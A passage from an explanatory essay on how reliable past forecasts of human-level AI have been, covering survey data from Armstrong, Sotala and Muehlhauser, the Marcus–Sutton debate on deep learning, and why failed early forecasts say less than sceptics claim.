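| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, though Armstrong calls the data "incredibly sparse". People who work on general AI expect it soonest. They may know more than the other groups, or they may have chosen the field because they were optimistic. Every group except "others" still favours 10 to 25 years, but nearly two thirds of all the predictions fall outside that range.

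Forecasts that always put a breakthrough the same number of years away wouldn't prove that forecasters were biased, either. Suppose a breakthrough has a 3.5% chance of happening in any given year, whatever happened before. The chance that it comes within 20 years is then about 50%, both today and after decades of waiting. A well-informed forecaster would keep answering "about 20 years" until it happened. But in practice, decades of waiting should make people doubt that the yearly chance is as high as 3.5%.

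The sample is the larger problem. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in this collection came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists in the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The collection had only three individual forecasts from 1971 to 1992. Armstrong and Sotala also reduced each survey to its median answer, so a survey of dozens of scientists counted as much as one person's guess.

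Muehlhauser concludes that optimism was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973, but was less widespread than people now say. At a panel discussion in 1961, John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", told John Pierce of Bell Labs that his sceptical picture of computers was almost completely false. Marvin Minsky added that an IBM 704, a computer from the 1950s, might match people in fairly broad areas if it had more memory, though he doubted it. Pierce, who said he was no expert on computers, was not persuaded and replied, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?"

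### Marcus and Sutton on deep learning

The argument over expectations continued with deep learning. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus listed ten concerns, including that deep learning needs too much data, transfers poorly to new situations and has no natural way to handle hierarchical structure, such as clauses inside clauses. One of his examples was a network that played the video game Breakout well but failed when researchers moved the paddle slightly or put a wall in the middle of the screen. Marcus wanted to keep deep learning, but he thought that general intelligence would also require other techniques, especially programs that operate on explicit symbols and rules.

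In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concluded instead from the field's history that general methods which can use more and more computation eventually beat methods with built-in human knowledge. In chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, built-in knowledge helped at first, but progress then slowed, and methods based on search or learning overtook the earlier ones as computing became cheaper. He wanted researchers to build systems that can make discoveries, rather than build in what people have already discovered.

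Brooks replied within days that people had merely moved their knowledge elsewhere. Convolutional networks, for example, work well because their designers built in the idea that an object is the same wherever it appears in a picture.

Marcus's list describes the networks of 2018 better than those of 2026. Training still takes enormous amounts of data, but models can now learn some new tasks from a few examples in a prompt, and GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people typically need. Small networks fail on sentences nested more deeply than those in their training data, though large language models usually follow the rules of syntax in new text. Marcus's point about transfer has held up best for robots. A small change in the camera's position can still ruin a robot's performance if it was trained on narrow data, much as moving the paddle did in Breakout.

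Sutton was largely right about language, code and mathematics, where general networks with more data and computation have made most of the progress. But more computation and more data of the same kind often don't help with a new domain. For example, adding sketches to CLIP's training data improved its recognition of sketches more than adding photographs did. Sutton said in 2025 that language models depend heavily on human knowledge in the form of text, and that systems that learn from their own experience may overtake them.

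Supporters of both Marcus and Sutton can cite the coding agents that solved Brainfuck problems by writing Python programs to generate the code. Marcus has argued that models with such tools are partly symbolic systems, as he had recommended. GPT-5.4 solved far fewer problems without these generators, so the symbolic tool contributed a great deal. A supporter of Sutton could answer that the model learned to write the generators and nobody gave it rules for Brainfuck. The two sides still disagree about whether people have to design the symbolic part or a general learner can acquire it.

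### From past error to present doubt

Until human-level AI exists, every forecast of it whose date has passed must have been too early, and nobody can yet say whether any other forecast is too late. This makes the record of early forecasts less informative than it seems, though sceptics often cite it to argue that today's forecasts are probably too early as well.

Suppose 100 people each forecast a different year, from 1980 to 2079, for the arrival of a machine that will actually arrive in 2030. About half of them are too early and half too late, so the group as a whole isn't biased. But by the start of 2026, 46 of the forecasts have failed and none has succeeded, so the group's record looks as bad as that of people who were far too optimistic.

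A fair sample would have to include the people who named distant dates or gave none, and its forecasts would have to be specific enough to check. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* reports that old long-range forecasts are often too vague to judge and rarely include the forecaster's level of confidence. Without that, it's hard to tell whether a wrong date was a bad mistake or a reasonable guess.

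The inference also depends on how similar the old forecasts are to the new ones. Simon was extrapolating from a few programs with hand-written rules. Forecasters today have years of measurements from systems that learn from data, which is better evidence, though contamination can distort it. Armstrong and Sotala add that people predict progress fairly well when it takes only work and money, but not when it needs a new idea. A forecast based on more computing power is therefore convincing only if its author can show that no new idea is necessary, which nobody has done for general intelligence.

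Sceptics have also made mistakes. Brooks recalls that many researchers were sure backpropagation, the training method behind deep learning, had no future. "They were wrong," he writes, although he adds that it wouldn't have been surprising if they had been right. In 2017, a few years before language models became widely useful, he himself called deep learning's success an isolated event, though he wrote in the same MIT Technology Review essay that people were probably underestimating AI's long-term prospects. Anyone who doubts today's optimists because Simon and Minsky were wrong has the same reason to doubt today's sceptics.

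Forecasts have been both too early and too late, which is a reason for wider ranges rather than later dates. Armstrong and Sotala also recommend much more uncertainty. But promised dates for driverless cars and household robots have mostly been too early, including recent ones from people who used deep learning, so there is better reason to doubt the next such promise than to doubt AI in general.

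Past errors also give good reason to distrust the inference that a system that succeeds at one task can do everything a person with that skill could do. People made this inference about chess programs and again about networks that read medical scans, although the methods had little in common. A forecast that hospitals will soon need fewer radiologists, for example, requires evidence of how the networks perform at hospitals outside their training data and on the rest of a radiologist's work.
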